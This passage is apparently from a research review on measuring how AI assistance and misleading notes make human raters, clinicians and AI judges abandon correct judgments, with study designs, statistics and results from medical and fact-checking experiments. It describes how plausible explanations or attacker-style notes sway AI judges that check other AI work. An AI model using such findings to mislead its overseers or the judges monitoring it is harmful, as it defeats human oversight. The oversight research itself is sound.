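Those 5 points are a net difference, because an aid might talk some evaluators out of correct answers while helping others keep correct answers they would otherwise have abandoned. The limits from the previous section also apply to the second answers of evaluators who were right at first. The control group kept 96% of its correct judgments and the aided group kept 91%, so the aid caused the loss of between 5% and 9% of initially correct judgments.

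The control group has to match the timing of the main experiment, because people are likely to be less consistent over a month than over a minute. For a two-session experiment, *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* offers a model. It had 39 readers rate the same mammograms twice, at least a month apart and in a new order each time, with no aid on either occasion. (Each image appeared for only half a second, so the model is the schedule and not the task.)

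Some experiments provide a noise floor even though they weren't designed to. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read chest X-rays alone and then with one version of a detection program. A month later they read the same X-rays alone again, then with the other version. Each radiologist therefore read every X-ray twice unaided, and the rate of disagreement between those two readings is a noise floor. It is imperfect because the radiologists had already seen the first version's output before their second unaided reading.

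### Placebo messages

The wording of the request for a second answer can itself make evaluators change their answers. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of how easily AI judges change their verdicts, cites an earlier experiment in which the question "Are you sure?" lowered language models' accuracy by 5 to 25%. If the control group got this question while the aided group got a neutral prompt, the noise floor would be misleadingly high.

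A placebo message separates the effect of what the aid says from the effect of seeing any message. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave AI judges an image, a question and a proposed answer, sometimes with an explanation of why the answer was right. In one condition, the explanation was generic filler that didn't mention the image. Among wrong answers that a judge had first called "definitely incorrect", the judge accepted 36–39% after a plausible explanation and 10% after the filler. So text that gave no reasons could have produced more than a quarter of the reversals that followed a plausible explanation.

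A neutral placebo is hard to write. As a second control, Cai and colleagues used explanations borrowed from other questions in the same field, and judges rejected correct answers 30.7 percentage points more often than with no explanation. The judges may have treated the mismatch as a sign that the answer was bad. An experimenter who used those explanations as the baseline would have subtracted a large effect unrelated to ordinary noise. It's safer to include both a placebo group and a group that gets no message, and to check that the two behave alike.

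Placebos can also isolate the effect of one part of a message. *Grounded but Not Immune* varied the notes it gave an AI judge that was listing the errors in another AI's work. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo of the same length. Notes claiming that an error was present moved the judge much more, so most of the effect came from the claim, though a more authoritative source strengthened it.

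### Repeated runs of AI judges

AI judges make some of this easier. An experimenter can start a fresh conversation for each judgment, so the judge does not remember the case and has no first answer to defend. The same judge can assess the same item many times in each condition, which no human could do without being influenced by earlier judgments.

AI judges still need a noise floor, because they don't always give the same verdict twice. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) ran an AI judge eight times on each of 774 pieces of work. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the pieces, and a single verdict differed from the majority about 2.3% of the time. *Jagged Judges* found more variation when it repeated the same request, added a meaningless string of characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments. On average, 2–9% of verdicts changed,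 depending on the model, even with random sampling turned off wherever the model allowed it.

An average score can stay stable while individual results change. *AutoOnboarder* (Arora and Liu, 2026) tested AI agents that had to fill in insurance forms, or stop and explain if a patient's record contained an error. One agent went through the same 180 cases three times and scored 0.309, 0.294 and 0.298 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 19 cases switched between success and failure across runs. For a second agent, 24 cases did.

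A common way to reduce noise is to run the judge three times and take the majority verdict, as *Grounded but Not Immune* did both with and without its misleading note, but some noise remains. If a judge gets an item right 90% of the time, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If it gets the item right 70% of the time, the majority is still wrong 21.6% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, the judge assessed a list of musical instruments in a museum. It passed the list in two of three runs without the note and failed it in all three with the note. *Grounded but Not Immune* calls this weaker evidence than a case where the judge was unanimous without the note. A third set of three runs, again without the note, would have shown how often such reversals happen by chance.

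With enough runs, measuring how much the aid changes the chance of a right verdict on each item is more natural than counting flips. A judge that is right in all eight runs without the aid and in none with it has clearly been talked out of its verdict. A fall from six right verdicts to four is much harder to interpret, and calling it a flip or a non-flip would be arbitrary.

### When the ground truth is wrong

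An error in the ground truth can cause a helpful flip to be counted as a harmful one. Suppose fact-checkers have wrongly labeled a sentence accurate, and a rater makes the same mistake. If the aid then reveals the problem and the rater changes the answer to "inaccurate", the experiment will count this correction as the loss of a correct judgment.

Suppose raters judge 80% of 1,000 sentences correctly without the aid, and the aid's true flip rates are 5% for harmful flips and 50% for helpful ones. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, the measured rates will be 5.6% and 42%, so the aid will look slightly more harmful and much less helpful than it is.

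Real label errors are probably worse than random ones because they tend to occur on the same items where evaluators waver. In *Jagged Judges*, the best simple predictor of whether a judge would change its verdict was whether nine AI models had initially disagreed about the item. The paper notes that such items may also be the hardest to label with confidence.

Researchers can remove suspect questions before the experiment. Cai and colleagues dropped questions that GPT-5.4 answered wrongly or flagged as ambiguous or mislabeled. This also removes some questions that are merely difficult, and an aid may do the most damage on difficult questions. Alternatively, experts can recheck the labels after the experiment. They need to review some unchanged judgments and helpful flips as well as the harmful flips. If they review only the harmful flips, every label they correct will make the aid look better.

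An AI that scores written answers against the ground truth can make mistakes too. Arora and Liu hand-labeled 184 of the reasons their agents gave for stopping, without relying on the scoring model's verdicts, and their labels matched the model's in all 184 cases.

### The mix of cases

A harmful flip rate belongs to the set of cases that produced it. Suppose evaluators lose 40% of their correct judgments when the aid is wrong and 2% when it is right. If the aid is wrong on half of the cases they first judged correctly, the overall rate is:

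0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%

If it is wrong on a tenth of them, the rate is:

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%

Experimenters tend to include plenty of wrong advice, because rare errors give them little to study. The 21% from such a test would badly overstate the losses with an aid that is usually right. Readers can correct for this only if the study reports separate loss rates for correct and wrong advice, which they can then reweight using their own aid's error rate. This must be the error rate on cases the evaluators first got right, which may be lower than the rate on all cases because people and AI systems often struggle with the same ones.

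Reweighting also assumes that the 40% and 2% rates stay the same when the aid's error rate changes, but they may not. Someone who sees the aid fail in half the cases will learn to be suspicious, while someone whose aid fails one time in ten may stop checking. If that second person gives in to 60% of the wrong advice instead of 40%, the overall rate is 7.8%, not 5.8%. An experimenter can test for this by giving two groups aids with different error rates and comparing how often each group gives in when the aid is wrong.

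*Grounded but Not Immune* illustrates how much the mix of notes matters. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, abandoned 78 correct verdicts and corrected 81 wrong ones when a note contradicted its verdict. Accuracy across all cases barely changed, from 74.7% to 75.1%. In the same set of responses, accuracy fell to 66.8% when counting only the notes that argued for a wrong verdict, as an attacker's would.

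The design should also account for how difficult the items are. *Jagged Judges* chose borderline items for its main tests. On an ordinary sample from one of its datasets, verdicts changed 5.3 to 12.7 percentage points less often under most kinds of pressure. Selecting cases is also common in medicine. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of experiments on reading medical images, found that 67% of them selected cases by something beyond the disease in question. Eleven chose difficult cases, and four raised the share of patients with the disease.

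That last kind of selection matters for oversight because an aid that makes evaluators more accepting will turn some correct judgments of flawed work into wrong ones, and may turn some wrong judgments of sound work into correct ones. A test made up mostly of sound work could miss almost all of the losses. Reporting results separately for flawed and sound items lets readers reweight for this selection too.

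### Statistical tests and sample size

McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two yes-or-no results for the same cases, and Nuutinen and Leskelä list it among the tests used in clinical experiments. It excludes cases where the evaluator was right both times or wrong both times, and tests whether the remaining flips split more unevenly between harmful and helpful than expected if both kinds were equally likely. With *b* harmful flips and *c* helpful ones, the usual statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

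For Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 78 harmful and 81 helpful flips, McNemar's statistic is 9/159, or about 0.06. This is far from significant, as it should be, because the test measures only the net change. A judge with one flip in each direction would also get a non-significant result. To find out whether an aid causes losses, an experimenter has to compare the harmful flip rate in the aided group with the rate in the control group.

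Small experiments can miss even one-sided changes. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether AI judges notice that a document is out of date. In one condition, with only 24 items, Gemini caught five more faults than before and lost none, but the result was not significant. With five changes in one direction and none in the other, the exact version of McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 0.0625, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and a sixth change in the same direction would have brought it below the cutoff.

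An experiment needs about 380 initially correct judgments per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 9% and 4% at the 5% significance level. If unaided accuracy is 80%, that means about 475 judgments in total per group. Even then, an estimated difference of 5 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 8.5 points.

Those numbers assume that every judgment is independent, which is rarely true. Some people are easier to persuade than others, so 20 judgments from one person contain less information than one judgment from each of 20 people. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of eligible judgments per evaluator and *ρ* measures how alike one evaluator's judgments are. With 20 judgments each and a *ρ* of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so the 380 judgments per group become about 1,100,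 which takes about 55 evaluators per group.

Few medical experiments have close to that many participants. The median in the review of image-reading experiments was six readers. Most of the 29 experiments that Nuutinen and Leskelä reviewed had between 2 and 16 participants, and no research team explained how it had chosen the number of experts.

Judgments also cluster by item. If 50 raters all fall for the same misleading critique, there are 50 harmful flips but only one bad critique, and a different set of items might have contained none or three. Running an AI judge 50 times on one item has the same limitation. A sound analysis accounts for clustering by both evaluator and item, either with a statistical model that includes them as separate sources of variation or by repeatedly resampling both.

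Finding no harmful flips doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Seeing no harmful flips in 300 eligible cases is still compatible with a rate of about 1%. Only cases that could have flipped count toward *n*, so if the aid was wrong in 30 of those 300, the loss rate on wrong advice could still be about 10%. The rule also applies to helpful flips. In one set of tests in *Grounded but Not Immune*, the misleading note corrected none of a judge's 37 wrong verdicts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 8%.

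### A protocol to run

The following plan suits human raters who mark AI-written sentences as accurate or inaccurate, with an AI critique as the aid. It assumes that raters are right about 80% of the time without the critique. Before the main experiment, a small pilot should check that figure and measure how much raters and items vary.

1. Draw 300 sentences at random from the work the raters would really be checking. Have two experts label each one without seeing the critiques, and settle their disagreements before the experiment starts.

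2. Generate one critique per sentence with the real aid, and record whether its conclusion is right. Don't add extra wrong critiques to the main test.

3. Recruit 240 raters and assign them at random to four groups of 60. Each rater judges 25 sentences, so every sentence gets five raters per group.

4. Ask the first three groups for an answer, then show the first group the critique, the second group neutral text of the same length, and the third group nothing. Ask all three for a final answer in the same words after the same wait. Show the fourth group the critique from the start and ask for one answer.

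5. Pay for accuracy on both answers, and don't tell raters how they are doing.

6. Have experts who don't know which group a judgment came from recheck the labels of all the sentences where raters changed their answers, along with a random sample of the rest.

7. For each of the first three groups, publish the two-by-two table of right and wrong answers before and after. Split it by whether the critique was right and by whether the sentence was accurate.

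8. Subtract the third group's harmful flip rate from the first group's. This is the loss that comes from adding the critique. Then subtract the second group's rate from the first group's to see how much of that loss depends on what the critique says. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling both raters and sentences.

9. Compare final accuracy in the first and fourth groups, especially on sentences where the critique was wrong. If the fourth group does worse there, answering first was probably protecting people, and the flip counts understate the losses in ordinary use. The unaided answers from the other groups can then provide upper and lower limits for the fourth group, calculated separately for easy and hard sentences.

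10. Reweight the results before applying them to an aid with a different error rate or to a different mix of work.

Each group will produce about 1,200 initially correct judgments, enough to detect a difference such as 9% versus 4% under the assumptions above. If the critique is wrong one time in ten, only about 120 of those judgments, spread over 30 sentences, will involve wrong advice. Anyone who needs a precise loss rate for wrong advice should add more sentences before adding more raters.

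For an AI judge, repeated runs replace the groups. The AI judges each sentence eight times without the critique, eight times with it and eight times with the neutral text, in a new conversation each time. It then judges each sentence eight more times without the critique, and the difference between the two unaided sets serves as the noise floor.

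## How often have decision aids misled clinicians who were right?

In the few medical experiments that recorded answers both before and after clinicians used an aid, the clinicians abandoned between 10% and 30% of their initially correct answers. The papers usually report a smaller figure because they divide the number of abandoned answers by all cases rather than by the cases clinicians first got right. Clinicians abandon far more correct answers when the aid is wrong, but most studies of wrong advice compared averages and didn't count how often individual answers changed.

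### Clinicians who answered twice

In the prescribing experiment in Goddard's thesis, 26 British general practitioners (GPs) each read 20 short patient cases. For each case, they wrote down what they would prescribe, saw a recommendation from a simulated decision-support program, and answered again. The recommendation was wrong in 156 of the 520 case readings (30%).

After seeing the advice, the GPs corrected 68 wrong prescriptions and changed 27 right ones to wrong ones, so the number of correct prescriptions rose from 262 to 303. Goddard reports the harmful changes as 5.2% of all cases, but they are 10.3% of the prescriptions that were right before the advice.

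The thesis also divides the 27 losses by the 156 pieces of wrong advice, which gives 17.3%. But GPs were wrong about half the time on their own, so in many of those 156 cases they had no right prescription to lose. If the wrong advice was spread evenly across the cases GPs got right and wrong on their own, about 79 pieces contradicted a right prescription, and GPs accepted roughly a third of those. By the same reasoning, they accepted about 38% of the right advice that could have corrected a mistake, which is only slightly higher.

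Both flip rates are probably a little too high because the scoring counted some vague answers as flips. The GPs answered in free text, and some left out the dose. If a GP then added the right dose, Goddard scored the first answer as wrong. If the GP adopted a wrong dose from the program, Goddard scored the first answer as right.

Goddard's systematic review found that clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing an aid's advice in 6% to 11% of all cases. The studies it covered didn't report how often their aids were wrong, so this range doesn't show how easily wrong advice swayed the clinicians.

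Even an aid that recommends nothing can lead clinicians to abandon correct answers. McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2013), in *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*, asked 110 primary care physicians 14 yes-or-no questions about treatments. Each physician then searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for evidence on four of the questions, usually two they had answered correctly and two they had answered wrongly, without being told which were which. At the end they answered all 14 again.

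This experiment has something most of the others lack, a noise floor. The physicians answered the remaining questions twice without searching, and they still changed some of their answers:

| Clinicians and aid | Judgments | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPs with simulated prescribing advice | 520 | 27 of 262 (10.3%) | 68 of 258 (26.4%) |
| Physicians, questions they searched | 440 | 41 of 222 (18.5%) | 84 of 218 (38.5%) |
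| Same physicians, questions they didn't search | 1,114 | 44 of 746 (5.9%) | 35 of 368 (9.5%) |

Subtracting the last row from the one above it shows that searching accounts for about 13 percentage points of harmful flips and 29 points of helpful ones. The GPs in the first row had no such control, so it is unknown how much of their 10.3% was ordinary wavering. Wavering also depends on the question. Nearly a quarter of the 44 unprompted harmful flips came from a single question, about whether treating gum disease in pregnant women reduces early births.

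Searching raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but that gain depends on how many of the initial answers were right. Half of the searches started from a right answer by design, whereas the physicians had answered 62.3% of the 14 questions correctly. With that starting accuracy and the same rates of switching from right to wrong and from wrong to right, the net gain would have been about 3 points.

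A smaller study by McKibbon and Fridsma found almost no net gain. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* reports that 23 clinicians answered 46 questions using whatever sources they liked, and their right answers rose from 18 to 19. McKibbon and colleagues report that 11% of the answers in that study, or about five, changed from right to wrong. The clinicians therefore lost about five of their 18 right answers (28%) and gained about six others. Because they started with only 18 right answers, the true rate of loss could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

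In a larger study from 2005, Westbrook had clinicians answer eight questions with an online search system, and the share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%. The system produced errors in a small proportion of cases. Because 71% of answers were wrong at the start, far more answers could improve than get worse.

Some published counts of right answers turning wrong don't show that people abandoned correct judgments. *Investigating the role of internet-based educational application in the dental sciences* lists 55 of 180 answers as going from right to wrong after internet use, which would be more than half of the 105 that started out right. But in those 55 cases, the students and clinicians had answered correctly and then failed to record evidence supporting the answer.

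### What happens when the aid is wrong

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student worked through nine patient cases, each with a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. In three cases, the software warned about the dangerous medicine. In another three, it falsely warned about a safe medicine instead. In the other three, it gave no warnings, and the students knew it wasn't checking.

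| Student's error | No warnings | Correct warnings | Wrong warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Each student saw each case only once, so changes from right to wrong can't be counted directly, but comparing separate groups still puts limits on how common they were. Students caught 50.9% of the dangerous medicines when working alone and 22.2% when the software wrongly gave no warning, so the missing warnings led them to miss at least 56% of the dangerous medicines they would otherwise have caught. False warnings led them to drop between 61% and 69% of the safe medicines they would otherwise have prescribed.

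These rates are very high, given that the students had a drug reference built into the software and were told to check it and to believe it over the warnings. They were also told that the warnings were highly accurate but occasionally incorrect. Across all types of prescribing error, correct warnings reduced the total by 58.8% and wrong ones increased it by 86.6%. If students responded the same way regardless of how often the software was right, it would need to be right in about 60% of cases to prevent as many errors as it caused.

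The best-known figures for mammograms come from the experiment with 27 radiologists, in which 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, compared how often readers chose the right category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks:

| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
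| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

These drops compare readers' accuracy when the suggestion was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. They don't count how often readers abandoned a correct judgment. Because readers always saw a suggestion, part of each drop reflects the help they got from right suggestions, not harm from wrong ones. For example, if inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions would have added about 20 points and wrong ones would have taken away about 40, and only the 40 points would be harm.

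*Augmentation or erosion?* describes another mammography experiment, which did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. If those medians are close to the averages, the readers using the prompts missed at least 45% of the cancers in this group that they would have found alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also spent less time looking at the cancers the AI hadn't marked. As with the silent prescribing software, the readers missed these cases without the aid presenting any argument against them.

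Language models give reasons with their advice, which makes it more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians and left the recommendations unaltered for the rest.

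Physicians who received unaltered advice ranked the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice contained planted errors. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%. Only three of the second group's six cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in right diagnoses on the altered cases was about 29 points. The effect on those who read the bad advice may be larger still, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician.

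No group in the trial worked without ChatGPT, so the comparison shows how much worse physicians did with planted errors than with good advice. They might have got some of the cases with planted errors wrong on their own. Of all these tests of wrong advice, the prescribing and eye-tracking experiments come closest to measuring harmful flips, because they include a proper unaided condition.

### Does experience protect?

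Experience seems to offer some protection. In Goddard's experiment, GPs with more years of practice changed fewer answers after seeing the advice (a rank correlation of −0.61), but they were not significantly more accurate than their juniors before or after it. The less experienced half changed more right answers to wrong ones, though the difference could have been chance (*p* = 0.07). The experienced GPs seem to have been more reluctant to change their answers rather than better at recognizing bad advice, and evaluators with that reluctance also turn down good advice.

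*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of discernment. The researchers showed X-rays of hands, arms and elbows to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Participants looked for signs of injury or disease, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced an AI, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations. Its mistakes were real rather than planted; it had performed well on its own test images but poorly on these, which came from a hospital.

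| Accuracy after all AI feedback | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |
| Qualified radiographers | +14.7 points | −4.3 points |

The qualified group gained slightly more than the students from right advice and lost less than half as much from wrong advice. They also reported changing their minds less often after seeing the AI's diagnosis (19.3% of occasions, against 32.7% for students). If they had just been more stubborn, they should also have gained less from right advice.

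This pattern is encouraging, but the data behind it are weak. The table shows changes in each group's average accuracy, which combine switches from right to wrong with switches from wrong to right. Participants judged single images first and whole examinations last, so seeing more views of the same bone could explain part of the change. Each participant saw only three examinations, and 43% of participants used a mobile phone. The qualified group's final figure for wrong advice is based on 39 judgments.

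When the suggestion was wrong in the mammogram experiment, very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

Even if experts do give in less often, they start with more right answers, so they can still lose more of them overall.

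Twenty hours of training in using AI did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from being misled. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much the training helped, if at all.

### Confidence, time pressure and ease of checking

People change their answers mostly when they are unsure of them. The GPs in Goddard's study rated their confidence on a six-point scale, and those who changed any answers averaged 3.76 for the prescriptions they changed and 4.5 for the ones they kept. The GPs' confidence rose overall after the advice, although about four in ten of their final answers were still wrong.

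GPs who said they trusted the simulator changed more answers than those who didn't, but GPs' opinions of decision-support software in general made no difference. All four GPs who called the simulator unreliable had still changed prescriptions after seeing its advice, and two of them had made harmful flips.

Researchers often name time pressure as a cause of automation bias. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites reviews that found more of it when people had to decide quickly. An editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* says the usual rush of clinical work would probably add to such errors. The prescribing experiments provide little evidence either way. Goddard planned to test time pressure but dropped it when the first round of recruitment produced one volunteer. *Automation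 bias in electronic prescribing* reports no effect from interrupting students partway through some cases, perhaps because the half-finished order was still on the screen when they returned.

The same experiment made some cases more complex by adding more medicines and patient details, and this had no effect on automation bias. But students working without warnings missed 48.3% of the dangerous medicines in complex cases and 45.8% in simple ones, so the "complex" cases were barely harder. Goddard's hard cases really did lower unaided accuracy, and they still produced no significant increase in harmful flips. (There were only 27 to compare.)

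How hard the advice is to check may matter more than how hard the case is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Augmentation or erosion?* uses this contrast to explain why AI has helped doctors spot cancers but made little difference in a trial of diagnostic reasoning. In that trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This explanation is consistent with the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

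In earlier experiments cited by *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, some people looked up everything they needed to see that the automation was wrong, and followed it anyway. A direct warning may work better than easy access to information. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the traffic light is itself an oversight aid, and a green light on bad advice could make the advice harder to resist.

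*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

### From planted errors to real patients

Advice was wrong in 30% of cases in the GP and mammogram experiments, 43% in the X-ray study, and half of the aided cases in the student prescribing experiment. A hospital probably wouldn't keep using an aid that was wrong so often, so the overall losses in these experiments are a poor guide to practice until someone reweights them to match a realistic error rate. If GPs give up a third of their right answers when the advice is wrong, as they seem to have done in Goddard's experiment, and none when it is right, then an aid that is wrong on 5% of the cases they first get right would lower the harmful flip rate from about 10% to 1.7%. This assumes GPs would check a more reliable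 aid just as carefully.

The volunteers may not be typical either. A mailing to 3,005 GPs brought 23 visitors to Goddard's website, and those who took part could do so in their free time. Real clinics have more distractions, but mistakes there could hurt patients, which might make doctors more careful. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of real patients whose heart tracings software had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. These figures don't show how many errors were harmful flips, because some of the clinicians might have misread the tracing without the software.

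But a good aid in a well-run program can do more good than harm. In the largest trial, the Swedish MASAI trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes, 105,934 women had their screening mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method of two readers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

Those averages are still consistent with substantial losses. AI-supported reading missed 19.5% of the cancers, and standard reading might have caught some of these. By the limits for separate groups, AI-supported reading could have missed anywhere from none to about a quarter of the cancers that two readers would have found, while catching a larger number that they would have missed. Measuring the actual share would require reading the same mammograms both ways.

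Clinicians' unaided judgment may get worse with long use of an aid, and a one-session experiment can't detect this. In colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish endoscopy centers, doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time in the three months before AI arrived and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that a change in patients or season could explain the drop. If the doctors' skills did decline, a later count of how often AI turned their correct judgments into wrong ones would understate the harm, because it would leave out growths they could no longer find on their own.

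## Which kinds of AI assistance mislead people who check AI output?

AI verdicts that come with reasoning or a confidence score have misled raters the most. Quotations from web pages, shown without a conclusion, have misled them less on average. The best evidence is the DeepMind study of AI-written sentences, which showed different parts of one assistant's output to separate groups of raters. It is closer to AI oversight than the clinical experiments are, because the raters were checking an AI's work. The assistant also made its mistakes itself, rather than researchers planting them.

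### Sending people only the doubtful sentences

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence, and the majority label became the ground truth. Jain and colleagues then trained a version of Gemini to search the web, select quotations, reason about them and give a verdict.

This model first judged the sentences on its own. It checked each sentence 50 times, and about 33 of those attempts were in a usable format. The majority verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of usable attempts that agreed with it became its confidence. For example, if 20 out of 33 attempts came out as "accurate", the answer was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

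Confidence-based routing uses that number to decide who judges. Above 62%, the AI's verdict stood. At 62% or below, the sentence went to people, and their majority vote became the final judgment. The rule sent 280 sentences to people and left 1,638 with the AI. On the 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of unaided raters 71.3%. Handing them over raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%, a gain of about 30 sentences. (The researchers picked the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.)

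Jain and colleagues cite *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that human-AI teams often do worse than one of their members would alone. People especially struggle to improve on the AI's judgments when it is already the better judge. Jain and colleagues present routing as a way around this problem, since it gives people the cases where they are still better. It also makes the AI a risky assistant, because the AI is wrong on nearly 40% of the sentences that people see.

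### Ten versions of the same task

In the main experiment, researchers divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked unaided. The other nine saw the search results alone, the search results with quotations selected by the assistant, or mixtures of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. One of these nine groups saw a debate, with a full write-up for each answer. Everyone could search the web themselves, and the assisted groups were warned repeatedly that the material might be misleading.

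These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 doubtful sentences, counting each rater's judgment separately:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the assistant's accuracy.)

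Reasoning with verdicts helped raters the most when the assistant was right and hurt them the most when it was wrong. The two effects nearly canceled out, so their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of unaided raters.

Evidence was the only aid that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the assistant was right, and the small rise in accuracy when the assistant was wrong could easily be due to chance. Search results alone and the debate made no significant difference in either case, perhaps because raters ignored them.

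It is less clear which part of the output misleads people. When the assistant was wrong, a verdict with a confidence score produced a significant loss, but a verdict alone didn't. Jain and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on a verdict when they see it with something else. But at least one of the groups without a significant loss had an estimated effect of −0.34 on the statistical model's scale, almost the same as the −0.36 for a verdict with confidence, so the experiment doesn't show that a verdict alone is safe.

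Higher pay didn't solve the problem either. In a follow-up, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of raters who scored at least 80%. Unaided raters then got 67.1% of the assistant's problem sentences right, up from 61.4%. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than the unaided raters. The bonus seems to have made people more careful when they worked alone, so they made more correct judgments that the assistance could reverse.

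Because the groups were separate, these figures show net changes, not how many individual judgments flipped. The limits for such designs imply that reasoning with verdicts made raters lose at least a quarter of the correct judgments they would otherwise have made when the assistant was wrong. Evidence could have made them lose between 0% and 59% of those judgments, with gains at least as large hiding any losses. Each group supplied only about four ratings per sentence, too few to narrow these ranges much by analyzing sentences individually.

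### When the more misleading aid scores better

Evidence alone did better in this comparison partly because the assistant was wrong so often. Based on the accuracies in the table, reasoning with verdicts would do better than evidence alone wherever the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. The assistant was right on 87.7% of the full set of 1,918 sentences.

Suppose a company skipped the routing and had people check every sentence. If raters responded as they did on the doubtful sentences, they would be right about 81% of the time with reasoning and verdicts and 77% with evidence. But the assistant would be wrong on about 236 sentences, and raters would judge only 106 of those correctly with reasoning and verdicts, 45 fewer than with evidence.

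That calculation is only a rough guide, because people probably respond differently to easier sentences. It does agree with Jain and colleagues' finding that some of the other aids did better than evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident. A team that tests its aids on ordinary work and then uses the best one on doubtful cases could choose the wrong aid.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

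Evidence probably does less harm than a verdict because it gives a rater no answer to copy. The evidence may also be sound even if the verdict is wrong. In the strawberry example, a verdict based only on the 5 mg figure would be wrong, but a rater who saw all the quotations and no verdict could still answer correctly.

Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the quotations were misleading. They point out that the evidence may have been useful even when the verdict was wrong. Their result therefore doesn't show that raters can resist evidence chosen to deceive them.

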